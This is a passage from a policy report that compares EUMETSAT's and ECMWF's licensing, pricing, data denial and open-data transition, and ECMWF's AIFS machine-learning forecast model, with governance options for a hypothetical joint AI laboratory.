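The researcher may not use the image to run a daily forecasting service, and must make the results openly available. ECMWF may use the image in its forecasts but may not send the original measurements even to its own Member States. Otherwise, a country could get EUMETSAT's data through ECMWF without joining EUMETSAT. A company that uses the image only for its own business, for example to predict the output of its solar farms, pays €4,000 instead of €8,000.

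Israel's weather service owes €100,000 because Israel's national income per head is above $10,549 a year. Kenya's weather service pays nothing because the country's income per head is below that threshold. Montenegro's, at $10,480, is also below it, but the fee has no intermediate steps, so its weather service would owe the full amount if income per head were $70 higher.

EUMETSAT probably charges a public weather service more than twelve times as much as a private company so that a rich country can't get the benefits of membership for the price of a commercial licence. But even €100,000 is only about a sixth of what Iceland, the smallest contributor, paid as a member in 2024, so the fee gives a country little financial reason to join.

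### Official duty, business and emergencies

"Official duty" covers everything a weather service does internally, and outside work that governments require for defence, civil aviation or the safety of life and property. Each Member State defines the details for its own institutions and declares them to EUMETSAT. A state may include broadcasting, so one country's weather service could present television forecasts as an official duty while another's would have to buy a licence for the same work.

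When a weather service acts commercially, EUMETSAT treats it like a private company. If Germany's weather service went beyond its official duties and sold forecasts to wind farms, it would pay the same €8,000 as a private competitor. This stops public institutes from using free data to undercut private firms, although each government can still change which uses count as commercial by redefining official duty.

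EUMETSAT waives its charges in some cases where lives are at risk. Weather services in countries exposed to tropical cyclones get all Recommended Meteosat data free for their official duties. The fee table lists the Bahamas at €100,000, but on a plain reading the cyclone rule cancels that charge. During a disaster, the weather service of any non-member state can get the full set of Meteosat data free for a limited period.

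### Encryption and the ban on passing on raw data

EUMETSAT sends much of its data through EUMETCast, a broadcast service that delivers several terabytes a day by satellite and over ground networks (EUMETSAT, 2025). Users had 4,961 registered receiving stations at the end of 2024. Anyone with a suitable dish can pick up a satellite broadcast, so EUMETSAT encrypts restricted data and gives licensed users the equipment to decrypt it.

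The licence then has to control what recipients do with the data after decryption. EUMETSAT's (2023) licence for companies that make receiving equipment lets them use fresh data only to test and demonstrate their products. They may not pass on the data or the decryption equipment. EUMETSAT can ask how they use the data and can end their access immediately if they give too little information or do not reply.

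The ban on redistribution covers the original numerical data. A company may publish forecasts or pictures it makes from the data, and it owns what it makes. It may share the original data only with its subsidiaries and with similar companies that hold their own licence. EUMETSAT cannot see what users do with the data after decrypting it, so it relies heavily on their honesty and their fear of losing access.

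### Withholding American data in a crisis

The older Metop satellites carry four American instruments alongside the European ones. In a crisis or war, NOAA, the United States agency for weather and the oceans, may ask EUMETSAT to withhold these instruments' data, which is called data denial. The US military took part in the negotiations because the US government was merging its military and civilian weather satellites. American negotiators first wanted to decide alone when to cut off the data, according to Choi's *Europe Moves Ahead With Weather Satellite Blacklist*, but then agreed that EUMETSAT would do so at NOAA's request. But Lars Prahm, then EUMETSAT's Director-General, told SpaceNews that NOAA could order a cut-off for anyone outside the protected public institutions, so EUMETSAT would have little choice.

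EUMETSAT's *EPS Data Denial Guide* (2009) explains the procedure:

1. NOAA specifies the instruments and the users or regions to cut off.
2. EUMETSAT encrypts those data in the satellites' direct broadcast and blocks access to them on EUMETCast.
3. Priority users, mainly weather services and defence authorities in the United States and EUMETSAT's states, keep receiving the data. Those who use the direct broadcast must install new keys.
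4. Other registered users may lose the data for several hours. If NOAA has not excluded them, they should get new keys for the direct broadcast within 36 hours.

The cut-off applies only to data less than three hours old and in principle lasts no more than 120 days unless the parties extend it. Data from the European instruments remain available.

NOAA does not appear to have ever used this right, and there seems to be no public report of it doing so. Levinson reported in *West curbs Russia’s access to weather data* that observations from American satellites were still reaching Russia through EUMETSAT a month after the invasion of Ukraine. This is not conclusive, because those observations may have come from other satellites.

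The right to deny data will end with the older Metop satellites, because the policy's data denial clause does not cover the new generation. NOAA lists two of the older satellites as still operating. The first of their six successors was launched in August 2025, according to ECMWF's *Early exploitation of EUMETSAT’s Metop-D satellite* (2026).

### How EUMETSAT cut off Russia

When data denial was agreed, Prahm said EUMETSAT had no plans for a similar policy on its own instruments. In 2022 its Council achieved much the same by suspending licences. At a special meeting on 22 March, 26 days after the invasion began, it suspended those of all Russian and Belarusian users and ended data exchange and training with Russia's weather service "until further notice" (*Statement from EUMETSAT’s Director-General, Phil Evans*, 2022). EUMETSAT told Reuters it had 21 users in Russia. It had already stopped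 relaying EU satellite data to Russia on the European Commission's instructions. In June 2023 EUMETSAT's *International cooperation* (2020) page still listed the co-operation as suspended.

Weapons experts told Levinson that up-to-date wind measurements could help an attacker plan the release of a chemical or biological weapon. But the Council could not cut Russia off completely. EUMETSAT promised to keep supplying essential data worldwide, and would not say whether that included Russian users. Many weather datasets were also available online, though not in real time.

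The same suspension would achieve less today, because more of EUMETSAT's data are Core. EUMETSAT could stop sending Core data to a Russian user, but anyone else who has the data may pass them on. A licensor also cannot withdraw CC-BY-4.0 from a user who follows its terms.

### Graded access to a hosted AI model

A joint AI laboratory that hosted its model instead of distributing copies would have more control over the model than EUMETSAT has over its images, because the laboratory could check each request and refuse to answer.

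It would still need to know who was asking. The EU's rules for Copernicus data are a useful model. They set four levels of registration, which Marboe describes in *European Earth Observation Data Policy*. The right-hand column lists ways a laboratory could adapt them.

| Copernicus registration | Possible use for a hosted AI model |
|---|---|
| None, to search and view data | Short trials with strict limits |
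| Light, to download data | Everyday use by companies and the public |
| Intermediate, for selected groups | Larger allowances for members' universities and ministries |
| Strict proof of identity, for security reasons | Help with hacking or dangerous biology for vetted specialists |

The laboratory would need to check more than a user's identity, because the same request can be useful or harmful. A hospital's security team and a criminal might both ask the model to find weaknesses in the hospital's software. The laboratory could require proof that the user was responsible for that software, and look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A ministry might then refuse to use the model, since the laboratory's staff could read its confidential work. The laboratory could let members check their own requests, but it would have to trust those checks.

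EUMETSAT's "official duty" rule would be risky for a joint AI laboratory. The rule counts defence as an official duty and lets each government decide what else counts. One member could declare that breaking into foreign computers was an official duty, and the laboratory would have to help. Members would need to agree on a common list of permitted government uses before the model was ready.

The ban on passing on raw data would not work well either. EUMETSAT can let companies publish forecasts because nobody can reconstruct a satellite image from a storm warning. But a competitor could train a cheaper imitation of an AI model on millions of its answers. A single answer can also be dangerous, for example if it is a working program for attacking a power grid. The laboratory would therefore have to limit what the model produced as well as who could use it.

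A flat annual fee would be unsuitable too. Once EUMETSAT has paid for a broadcast, serving another receiving station costs it almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model takes computing time. If companies could use a large model as much as they liked for €8,000 a year, a few heavy users could occupy most of the machines. The laboratory would need to charge by use or set limits.

### Why delay protects weather data but not dangerous models

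A thunderstorm moving at 50 km an hour is 50 km away from where an hour-old image shows it. The image is still useful for research, but a warning based on it has little commercial value. EUMETSAT can therefore give the image away after an hour without losing many customers. Delaying the data also offers some protection against military misuse. Prahm said real-time data was "not all that useful" once it was more than three hours old, because clouds and winds change so quickly.

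An AI model also loses commercial value, though over months rather than hours. A laboratory could give its members exclusive use of a new model for six months and then open it to everyone, and members would still get something for their money.

The danger does not fall in the same way, because if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its instructions will work just as well six months later. Waiting helps only if people use the time to build defences. Software companies might need only weeks to repair the security holes a model had found, but a new vaccine could take much longer, and some hospitals would still be running old software after a year. The laboratory should widen access only when tests show that the defences work, however long that takes.

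Delay is more useful to a joint evaluation body, because the body can set it separately for each finding. It could tell a model's developer about a security flaw immediately, inform member governments the next day, and publish the details after the developer had fixed it. If criminals were already exploiting the flaw, it could warn everyone at once, much as EUMETSAT drops its fees during a disaster.

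### Suspending access in an emergency

It is easier to cut off a user's access to a hosted AI model than to a satellite broadcast, because closing an account stops all further use through it and no encryption keys need replacing. But the user would keep any answers already received and could switch to another model.

The Council's vote on Russia came almost four weeks after the invasion. An AI-assisted attack on a bank or hospital could be over in an afternoon, so the Director-General would need the power to suspend a user immediately. Access could then return after a week or two unless the Council voted to extend the suspension. This would limit the damage if the Director-General made a mistake or gave in to political pressure.

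A foreign company that supplied part of the model might also demand a right like NOAA's. The founders could accept it on similar terms, with the laboratory carrying out the request, a list of protected users and a time limit. But they should not copy the complete protection from data denial that members' weather services have, because the laboratory would have to block a ministry if hackers stole its password.

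It should also rehearse restricting access. EUMETSAT's guide tells users who lose data during a denial to check whether anyone has ever tested their station's decryption. A hospital that relied on an AI model would need to know beforehand how to work without the model and how to prove the hospital's identity to regain access.

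## How ECMWF sold its forecasts and then opened them

EUMETSAT still restricts its newest images. ECMWF restricted its forecasts in much the same way for about four decades. On 1 October 2025 it stopped charging for the data and let anyone redistribute it. It kept its fees for delivery and support, and nearly all its customers stayed for at least the first six months. A joint AI laboratory might hope to do the same by giving its models away and charging for help in using them.

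### Who owns a forecast

Under Article 15 of ECMWF's Convention, the Centre alone owns its forecasts and everything else it produces. Member States get free licences to patents, software and technical knowledge for their own weather forecasting. If another organisation holds the rights to any of these, the Centre must try to obtain them for its members.

Licensing is simpler when a forecast has one owner. If 23 states owned each forecast jointly, a company might need permission from all of them, and any one could hold out for a better price. A joint AI laboratory would have the same reason to own its models outright.

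Limiting the licences to weather forecasting would be harder to copy. The limit barely restricts ECMWF's members, because weather prediction software has little other use, whereas a general-purpose AI model has no single field to which it could naturally be limited. ECMWF's rules also let two-thirds of the member states extend the licences to other uses, regardless of how much each contributes. Under the same rule, 16 members of a 23-member AI laboratory could approve military use of its models over the objections of the governments that had paid for most of the work.

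### How ECMWF priced its data

ECMWF began selling data in the 1980s because its member governments asked it to, as Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues recount in *From Licensing to Open Access* (2026). The governments wanted some return on the computers they had paid for, and they wanted their own weather services to remain each country's main source of forecasts. ECMWF put the income back into its budget.

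The price of the data, called the information cost, depended on how many variables a customer wanted, over what area and in how much detail. ECMWF used a scheme originally designed for ECOMET, a sales group of European weather services, to convert each order into units, then charged a price per unit. Customers with very large orders paid a maximum charge instead, which was €100,000 a year until July 2023. Delivery cost extra, at first 20% of the information cost.

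A customer could buy from ECMWF or from the weather service of any Member or Co-operating State, including a foreign one. ECOMET (2022) drew up a model contract that leaves the seller's name blank and tells the seller to insert its own national law. In 2024, for example, the UK Met Office sold forecasts to the Global Change Research Institute in the Czech city of Brno. The order included ten-day forecasts of wind gusts, low cloud and soil temperature, and outlooks for the next 46 days. The contract uses the standard terms of ECMWF (2023) and lists these annual fees:

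| Item | Fee |
|---|---|
| Data | €3,912 |
| Extra charge for high-frequency data | €2,076 |
| Delivery of up to 1 gigabyte a day | €200 |
| Support package | €530 |
| Met Office handling | €250 |
| Total | €6,968 |

The data itself accounted for 86% of the bill.

Pidduck and colleagues put ECMWF's total income from information costs at €135 million, but they date it to 2008–2025 in one place and 2014–2025 in another. The average would be €7.5 million a year over the longer period and €11.25 million over the shorter one. The longer period seems more likely. A chart by ECMWF (2018) shows its annual income from these charges on a scale that ends at €6 million. If ECMWF earned no more than that in each year from 2014 to 2017, it would have needed almost €14 million a year from 2018 to 2025 to reach the total, yet its sales of every kind, including delivery, came to only about €15 million in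 2024. However, the administrative records that Pidduck and colleagues used start in 2014, which favours the shorter period, so the dates remain uncertain.

### Which services customers could resell

ECMWF's licence barred customers from passing on a forecast while it was "valid", which meant until 24 hours after the time it described. For example, customers could not pass on a forecast of Friday noon's temperature until noon on Saturday.

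Customers could still sell services based on the forecasts. They had more freedom if nobody could recover the original data from the service "without significant technical effort and/or expense". The licence called such a service non-retrievable.

A broadcaster could show a television weather map to anyone, for example, because viewers can see that Prague will be between 20 and 25 degrees but can't work out that the model predicted 22.3. A file listing the hourly wind at each of a customer's turbines might contain the model's original numbers almost unchanged. That would make it a retrievable service, which a company could sell only to known customers who would use it themselves and not pass it on.

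The boundary was vague, because people can disagree about how much effort is significant. According to Pidduck and colleagues, some customers made very small changes to the data just to get around the ban. Others built whole businesses on data that they presented as derived from ECMWF, though it was doubtful how much they had changed it. ECMWF eventually decided that truly transformed data was no longer its own and that nobody could market it as ECMWF's, so a company had to choose between using ECMWF's name and escaping the ban.

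ECMWF relied less on its own checks than on companies reporting their competitors. A company that had paid up to €100,000 for data would not want a rival to get it cheaply from somebody else, and it could compare the rival's numbers with its own copy. But the disputes took up a lot of staff time and annoyed customers.

### Why the states wanted open data

The states that had asked for the licences later pressed ECMWF to give them up. In 2019 the EU's Open Data Directive set the expectation that public bodies would let others reuse their data, preferably free of charge. The directive did not bind ECMWF, but most of ECMWF's member states belong to the EU. ECMWF's position was also awkward because it had been giving away Copernicus climate data since 2015 while selling its forecasts.

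In December 2019 the Council decided to open all the data in stages, with a target of 2026, according to ECMWF's later announcement. *ECMWF moves to final stages of open data transition*, by Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, dates the decision to December 2020, but the 2026 paper by the same lead authors gives December 2019.

The states disagreed more about the cost than about the goal. Any fall in sales might raise their contributions, and few governments would promise to pay more before they knew how large the loss would be. Denmark had funded its own weather service to release data, but ECMWF got no extra money to do the same. Rolf Brennerfelt, chair of the Policy Advisory Committee, acknowledged in ECMWF's announcement that the change brought "financial challenges" but said the benefits were greater.

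### A yearly target for lost income

ECMWF dealt with the uncertainty by deciding each year how much income from data it could afford to lose. Its staff estimated which forecasts they could open within that limit and what computers and network capacity they would need to deliver them. After opening the forecasts, they compared the actual loss with their estimate and used the result to plan the next year.

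ECMWF took the first large step on 9 October 2020, when it opened hundreds of forecast charts and its archive of past forecasts, including for commercial use (European Meteorological Society, *ECMWF's open data policy*). It opened current forecasts more slowly. The table combines ECMWF's price notices with the dates when it opened more forecasts.

| Date | Price per unit | Maximum charge per year | Open current forecasts |
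|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2023 | €0.50 | €100,000 | A basic set on a 44 km grid |
| July 2023 | €0.25 | €70,000 | The same |
| March 2024 | €0.25 | €70,000 | A larger set on a 28 km grid |
| July 2024 | €0.15 | €47,500 | Also everything on a 44 km or coarser grid |
| October 2025 | None | None | Everything |

At the 2020 price of €0.60 per unit, the Brno institute's basic data charge of €3,912 would have been about €9,400. From July 2024 the same order would have cost less than €2,350, because the 46-day outlooks it included also became open.

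Every year, ECMWF lost less income than it had predicted. *Progress on the implementation of the ECMWF open data*, by Kuilman, Parodi and colleagues, lists rising income from data among the difficulties of the change, because ECMWF had promised its members a controlled decrease. Cheaper data had attracted more buyers, and existing customers ordered more of it. The number of licensed users who took large volumes grew by 46% between 2020 and the announcement of full opening. ECMWF's total sales fell by 8% in 2024, but it had also cut its service charges by an average of 60% that July.

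After several such years, the Council brought the final step forward from 2026 to October 2025. The estimates had been too cautious, but that was reasonable because nobody had a comparable case to learn from. The caution also meant that ECMWF never had to ask governments to cover a sudden loss.

### What customers still pay for

Anyone may now use and redistribute all of ECMWF's forecasts, but may have to pay to download some of them. The ECMWF annual report describes the whole catalogue as "free and open to all", which overstates what is free. ECMWF is more precise in its *Open Data Roadmap*, where it promises a large subset at no charge and warns that delivery of the rest may cost money.

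The free subset had a 28 km grid when ECMWF opened the catalogue, and ECMWF planned to move to 9 km from 2026. Its computers produce more than 400 terabytes of data a day, so sending everything to everyone would be expensive, and few users could handle it. Customers who need more can choose among four service packages:

| Package | Main features |
|---|---|
| Basic | Delivery on ECMWF's timetable, support in office hours |
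| Bronze | Support at any hour, backup delivery |
| Silver | Requests outside the normal timetable |
| Gold | Full control over orders, access to the archive, early delivery |

ECMWF charges extra for the volume of data. With early delivery, it sends each part of a forecast as soon as it is ready, which it estimated would save 15 to 45 minutes on average. An electricity trader might pay to get forecasts sooner, but a researcher probably wouldn't.

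The open licence leaves a gap, because one customer can pay for delivery and then give the data to everyone else. Open-Meteo, which distributes weather data, pays ECMWF's service charge and, according to its *ECMWF transitions to open data*, passes on the main 9 km forecast without added delay.

Pidduck and colleagues nevertheless found little large-scale reselling. A competitor would need expensive equipment to match ECMWF's speed and reliability, and many customers prefer to get data from the organisation that made it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also distribute some of the data for free to attract customers for their computing services.

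A few customers have argued that ECMWF should drop its service charges as well. ECMWF has resisted, because its member states would then have to pay for deliveries to private companies. It does give weather services elsewhere in the world a 50% discount.

### The first six months

Pidduck and colleagues examined the period from October 2025 to March 2026. Fewer than 25 of the more than 480 organisations that had been paying for data ended their relationship with ECMWF, which implies that about 95% stayed. They also report that more than 93% kept a paid service agreement. The difference may mean that a few organisations stopped paying but continued to use the free data.

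Monthly downloads from ECMWF's own free portal rose by about a third, from about 980 terabytes before the change to 1,301 in December 2025. Downloads from Amazon's copy of the data averaged about 1,530 terabytes a month after the change.

The October opening probably explains only part of this. Users downloaded just over 400 terabytes a month from the portal in spring 2024 and, according to ECMWF's *Open Data Transition*, 833 in June 2025, so demand was already growing fast. The portal also offered only the free subset before and after the change, and the main improvement there in October was that ECMWF removed a one-hour delay.

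The evidence on customers has larger gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. Contracts usually last a year, so some organisations may have stayed only because theirs had not expired. The paper also counts customers rather than income, so its figures would not show a fall in what each customer paid. Under the fees in the Brno contract, a customer who kept the same delivery and support would now pay ECMWF €730 a year instead of €6,718, a drop of 89%, excluding the Met Office's handling fee.

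Pidduck and colleagues report that many customers spent some of their savings on better service packages, but they give no figure in euros. They also conclude that ECMWF kept more revenue than it had cautiously projected, which readers cannot check without the amounts. They do not report the cost of delivery because ECMWF's accounts are not detailed enough to separate it. All six authors work or used to work for ECMWF, and one was its Director-General during the change. The results are encouraging, but they do not yet show that service charges can replace the lost income.

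### Charging for service around a free AI model

A joint AI laboratory could publish a model's parameters and charge companies for running it reliably. Customers with important work would pay for that, as ECMWF's customers do. A hospital using the model to summarise patient records, for example, would want guaranteed service and someone to call when it failed.

The laboratory would face stronger competition than ECMWF, however. ECMWF's customers need a new forecast several times a day, and only ECMWF can supply it first. An AI company can download an open-weight model just once and then sell access to an identical copy. It can charge less than the laboratory because it did not pay for the training. Pidduck and colleagues expect ECMWF's approach to work best where customers depend on timely delivery and have few substitutes, but an AI laboratory's customers would have many substitutes.

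The laboratory would do better to sell things that outsiders can't easily copy, such as help from the engineers who trained the model or a promise to keep repairing it for ten years. Its position would also be closer to ECMWF's if it improved its model every week and customers needed the latest version.

Member states should not expect sales to pay for a joint AI laboratory. ECMWF had an excellent product and decades of experience selling it, but its sales in 2024 equalled only a fifth of what its member states contributed.

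A joint evaluation body could publish its testing software and charge for support in the same way. It would be safer to sell that support to hospitals, banks and ministries that want to find a model's faults before they use it than to developers, who might switch to a more lenient tester.

ECMWF can also justify giving data to countries that pay nothing, because its forecasts rely on observations that weather services around the world share freely. A joint AI laboratory would have a similar argument if it built on open-weight models from elsewhere, but if it trained everything itself, its members would give away their work and get little back.

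### Why a model can't be opened in the same way

ECMWF could reverse its decision at every stage. If sales had collapsed in 2024, the Council could have started charging again for the following year's forecasts, and those already released would soon have lost their value. A laboratory, by contrast, can't recall a model it has published.

Opening in stages would protect an AI laboratory's income better than it would protect the public. ECMWF opened coarse forecasts before finer ones, and a laboratory could likewise publish small models before large ones. But ECMWF was measuring how the same customers reacted to more of the same product, so several years of small losses were good evidence about the next year. Three harmless releases would be much weaker evidence about a fourth model that could do things the others could not, such as break into a company's network without help. The laboratory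 would have to test each model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, however well the earlier releases had gone.

Open release also makes it harder to know who the users are. ECMWF cannot tell where most of its open data goes, because the cloud companies that distribute it do not report their users' locations. This makes planning harder for a weather centre. An AI laboratory that released its model openly would not be able to see criminals using it, and would have no list of users to warn if the laboratory found a serious fault.

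### Copying a model through its answers

Even when a company keeps its model private, others can train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. AI companies often forbid customers to use distillation to build a competing product. Like ECMWF's old ban, this rule is meant to let customers use a product without letting them replace its supplier.

Google applies both kinds of rule to WeatherNext, its family of AI weather models. Its *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) distinguish retrievable from non-retrievable services in almost the same words as ECMWF's licence. They also list changes too small to count, such as recolouring a map, compressing a file or adjusting every number by a percentage. Such a list could have spared ECMWF some disputes. The restrictions originally lasted until 48 hours after the time a forecast described,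 but Google has since cut this to one hour, after which anyone may share the data.

Pidduck and colleagues suggest that Google's adoption of the distinction shows it captures something important about valuable weather data. Google may also have adopted it because the wording is familiar in the industry, since OpenWeather, a private company, uses the non-retrievable category in its licences too.

Google goes further for the models it runs on its cloud service, barring customers from using the models or their forecasts to develop a competing product. This is much harder to check than ECMWF's rule, which an expert can test by examining a single weather service and trying to recover the original numbers from it. An AI laboratory could not tell from any single answer whether a customer was copying its model. It would therefore have to limit how many answers a customer could collect and what the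 customer did with them. It could observe only the number of answers, and a determined company could hide that by spreading its questions over many accounts.

Competitors would be less help in enforcing such a ban. A weather company could compare a rival's forecasts with the data it had bought from ECMWF and find the same numbers. But an imitation of an AI model gives similar, not identical, answers, and outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on.

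The open licence ended ECMWF's disputes over copying because it allowed customers to copy the forecasts. Publishing a model's parameters would end similar disputes for a laboratory. Google has published the parameters of several WeatherNext models, including WeatherNext 2, under a licence that allows commercial use. A company that is barred from using Google's hosted version to train a competing model can therefore start from the published version.

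A laboratory that kept its model private only to earn money could tolerate some copying, as ECMWF did. A few dishonest customers cost ECMWF some sales, but the others kept paying. Contracts and the threat of legal action would not be enough if the model was kept private because it was dangerous. A single good imitation, published without the original's safeguards, would give everyone the abilities the laboratory had tried to withhold.

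## How the weather consortium built its own AI models

ECMWF gave away the ERA5 dataset for years before it opened its forecasts, and the dataset mattered more to AI companies than the forecasts did. ERA5 is a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, which ECMWF produces for the EU's Copernicus programme. In 2022 and 2023 Google, Huawei and NVIDIA used it to train forecasting models that matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on many standard measures. ECMWF then built its own AI model, which has been in daily service since February 2025. Building that model is the closest ECMWF or EUMETSAT has come to the work of a joint AI laboratory.

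### Past weather as training data

Raw weather records make poor training data because they have gaps and forecasting centres have changed their methods many times. ECMWF produced the ERA5 dataset by reanalysis, which means it ran one version of its forecasting system over past decades and corrected the model with observations from the time, as it does for a live forecast. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points about 31 km apart across the globe, even where nobody was measuring, and these values are physically consistent with one another.

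A machine-learning model can learn to forecast from ERA5 by taking the weather at one moment and predicting the weather six hours later. Forty years of data contain about 58,000 such pairs, and nobody has to label them by hand. According to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*, most of the world's leading AI weather models use ERA5 as their default training data. ECMWF has an interest in that claim, but it is consistent with what others report. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) reports that Google's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were both trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018.

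These models needed very little computing power to run. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports that they produce a forecast in a few minutes on one GPU, while a physics-based forecast needs roughly a thousand ordinary processors. But each forecast had to start from an up-to-date picture of the atmosphere, known as an analysis, which the companies still had to get every day from forecasting centres such as ECMWF.

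ECMWF could have been first, since it had the data and a large computer, and two of its scientists, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, published exploratory work on AI forecasting in 2018. In *What if?* (2024), Bauer, by then at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, looked back on the change. He thought public centres were in a strong position because they make the training data, but he also described a "fear of the public losing ownership over this important domain".

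### How AIFS learns the next six hours

ECMWF called its model AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, after its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). AIFS receives two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one current and one six hours old, and predicts the next one, six hours ahead. Each snapshot includes wind, temperature and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and conditions at the surface. The version that Lang and colleagues describe works in three stages:

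1. An encoder condenses the data from 542,080 grid points to 40,320.
2. A processor with 16 layers combines information from neighbouring regions and calculates how the weather will develop.
3. A decoder turns the result back into values for the full grid.

During training, a program compares each prediction with what ERA5 contains for that time, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error

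L = Σ aᵢ wᵥ (predictedᵢᵥ − actualᵢᵥ)²

where aᵢ is the area around grid point *i* and wᵥ is the weight that ECMWF gives to variable *v*. The sum covers every point and variable. ECMWF gave the upper atmosphere little weight, and AIFS turned out worse than the physics-based model there.

For a ten-day forecast, AIFS uses its own output as the next input, 40 times in a row. Mistakes can build up, so ECMWF also trained it on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days. ECMWF then trained the model further on the centre's own daily analyses from 2019 and 2020, because AIFS starts from such analyses in real use. The week on 64 GPUs mentioned earlier covers the whole process.

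Squared errors have the drawback of rewarding a model for hedging. Suppose the wind in a town is equally likely to be 0 or 30 metres a second, depending on which way a storm turns. A forecast of 15 always has a squared error of 225. A forecast of 30 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 900 the other half, so its average is 450. The model therefore learns to predict a moderate wind that will not occur. On a map, storms become weaker and details blur as the forecast extends further ahead.

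ECMWF changed the training rule for its ensemble version, AIFS ENS. During training, the model makes two forecasts from the same start, with different random noise added inside the processor. In simplified form, their error is

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2

where x₁ and x₂ are the two forecasts and y is what happened. The second part rewards the forecasts for differing from each other. In the storm example, two forecasts of 15 have an average error of 15, while two that each pick 0 or 30 at random average 7.5. The model now does better by producing realistic storms in different places than by producing one blurred storm.

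### From experiment to daily service

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | First experimental AIFS, with grid points about 110 km apart |
| February 2024 | Finer grid of about 31 km |
| 25 February 2025 | AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, enters daily service |
| 1 July 2025 | AIFS ENS, with 51 forecasts at a time, enters daily service |
| 12 May 2026 | Second version of both |
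| November 2026 | Prototype that forecasts directly from observations runs in real time |
| December 2026 | Experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead |

ECMWF kept improving the model after its launch. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes built-in limits that keep predictions physically consistent and substantially improve rain forecasts. The second version added ocean waves and more information about the land surface, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

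Over the same period, ECMWF ran several outside models, including GraphCast, every day as experiments. It stopped in May 2026, when it introduced the second version of its own model. During the experiments, weather services could compare the companies' models with ECMWF's on the same starting data.

### Accuracy and energy use

In tests on the weather of 2022, the early 2024 version of AIFS had errors about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's through most of the lower atmosphere. Its longer forecasts of the pattern of high and low pressure about 5.5 km up were as accurate as physics-based forecasts for the same day made more than 12 hours later.

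By the launch in February 2025, ECMWF (2025) was reporting gains of up to 20%. "Up to" matters here, because AIFS does better on some variables than on others. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, compared the two ensembles over a year of forecasts, from March 2024 to March 2025:

| Forecast | Better system |
|---|---|
| Conditions in most of the atmosphere above the ground | AIFS ENS, by up to 25% |
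| Temperature near the ground | AIFS ENS |
| Daily rain and snow, first half of the forecast | AIFS ENS |
| Wind near the ground | Physics-based ensemble |
| Temperature about 16 km up | Physics-based ensemble, by a margin that depends on the reference data |

AIFS ENS has had mixed results with extreme weather. In April 2025 Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably because its grid is coarser. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS predicted the temperatures of a heatwave in France more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did. It also had some odd faults, such as traces of rain in deserts and sudden false cold spells around the Red Sea.

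ECMWF says AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. Part of this saving probably comes from its coarser grid. A physics-based model with a 28 km grid would need about 30 times less computation than ECMWF's 9 km model, by the rule that halving the distance between grid points takes eight times the computation. If ECMWF used the 9 km model for comparison, the AI method itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 33.

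The figure also covers only the forecast itself. AIFS still needs the daily analysis, which Bauer says takes about as much computing as the physics-based forecast. A centre that switched entirely to AI forecasts but kept its physics-based analysis would therefore save about half the total, before counting the energy for training. ECMWF still runs the IFS as well, for fine detail and for the ocean's effects on the weather.

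When ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model in May 2026, the analyses changed too, so ECMWF had to retrain AIFS on samples of the new ones. According to its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, forecasts would have been worse with the old AIFS.

The prototype that runs directly from observations could end this dependence. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), it is trained only on measurements, without ERA5, and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of data. So far it uses data from only some of the available instruments. If it succeeds, anyone with access to the observations could make a forecast without ECMWF's analysis, and EUMETSAT's decisions about who gets fresh satellite data would matter more.

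### Shared software, separate models

National weather services wanted AI models that covered their own regions in more detail than a global model does. So ECMWF and several of these services developed Anemoi, a free software framework for preparing weather data, training models and running them every day. It comes with more than 150 ready-made training datasets. Germany's weather service used Anemoi to build AICON, which is now in daily use, and Norway's used it to build Bris, according to ECMWF's *DestinE AI Tooling Workshop* (2026).

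The joint machine-learning project that shares some of ECMWF's GPUs started in 2024, and the Norwegian and Swiss weather services lead it. Ehlert (2026) explains in *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* that the project has no central laboratory and its teams stay in their own institutes. They follow a common work plan and share results and trained models. For example, Belgian and Dutch researchers compared the two main designs for regional models and found them about equally accurate, so other services don't need to test both.

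Working this way also has drawbacks. Some services have well-developed systems for machine learning, while others still prepare data and check models partly by hand. A result from one country's computer can be hard to reproduce on another's. Ehlert, who works for the Swiss weather service, one of the project's leaders, gives no estimate of how much money or time the members have saved.

AI has also weakened the original reason for creating ECMWF, which was the cost of the computer. In 2024 AIFS could produce a ten-day global forecast on one GPU in two and a half minutes. ECMWF is now testing a package that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on "desktop-like machines" (Remete, 2026, *Forecast-in-a-Box*). One pilot is in Malawi, whose weather service could never have bought a supercomputer like ECMWF's.

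Making the training data and the daily analysis is now the expensive work. ECMWF has begun producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, and expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). Bauer expects that producing such datasets will require more computing power than any single weather centre has. European states may therefore still need ECMWF, but more for its data than for its forecasts.

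### Google's hurricane model

Google has meanwhile moved ahead in an important area, tropical cyclone forecasting. On 6 August 2026 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a paper in Nature on WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that predicts storms' paths, their strength and how far their winds will reach. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the rate of improvement over the past 20 years, a gain of that size would take about a decade.

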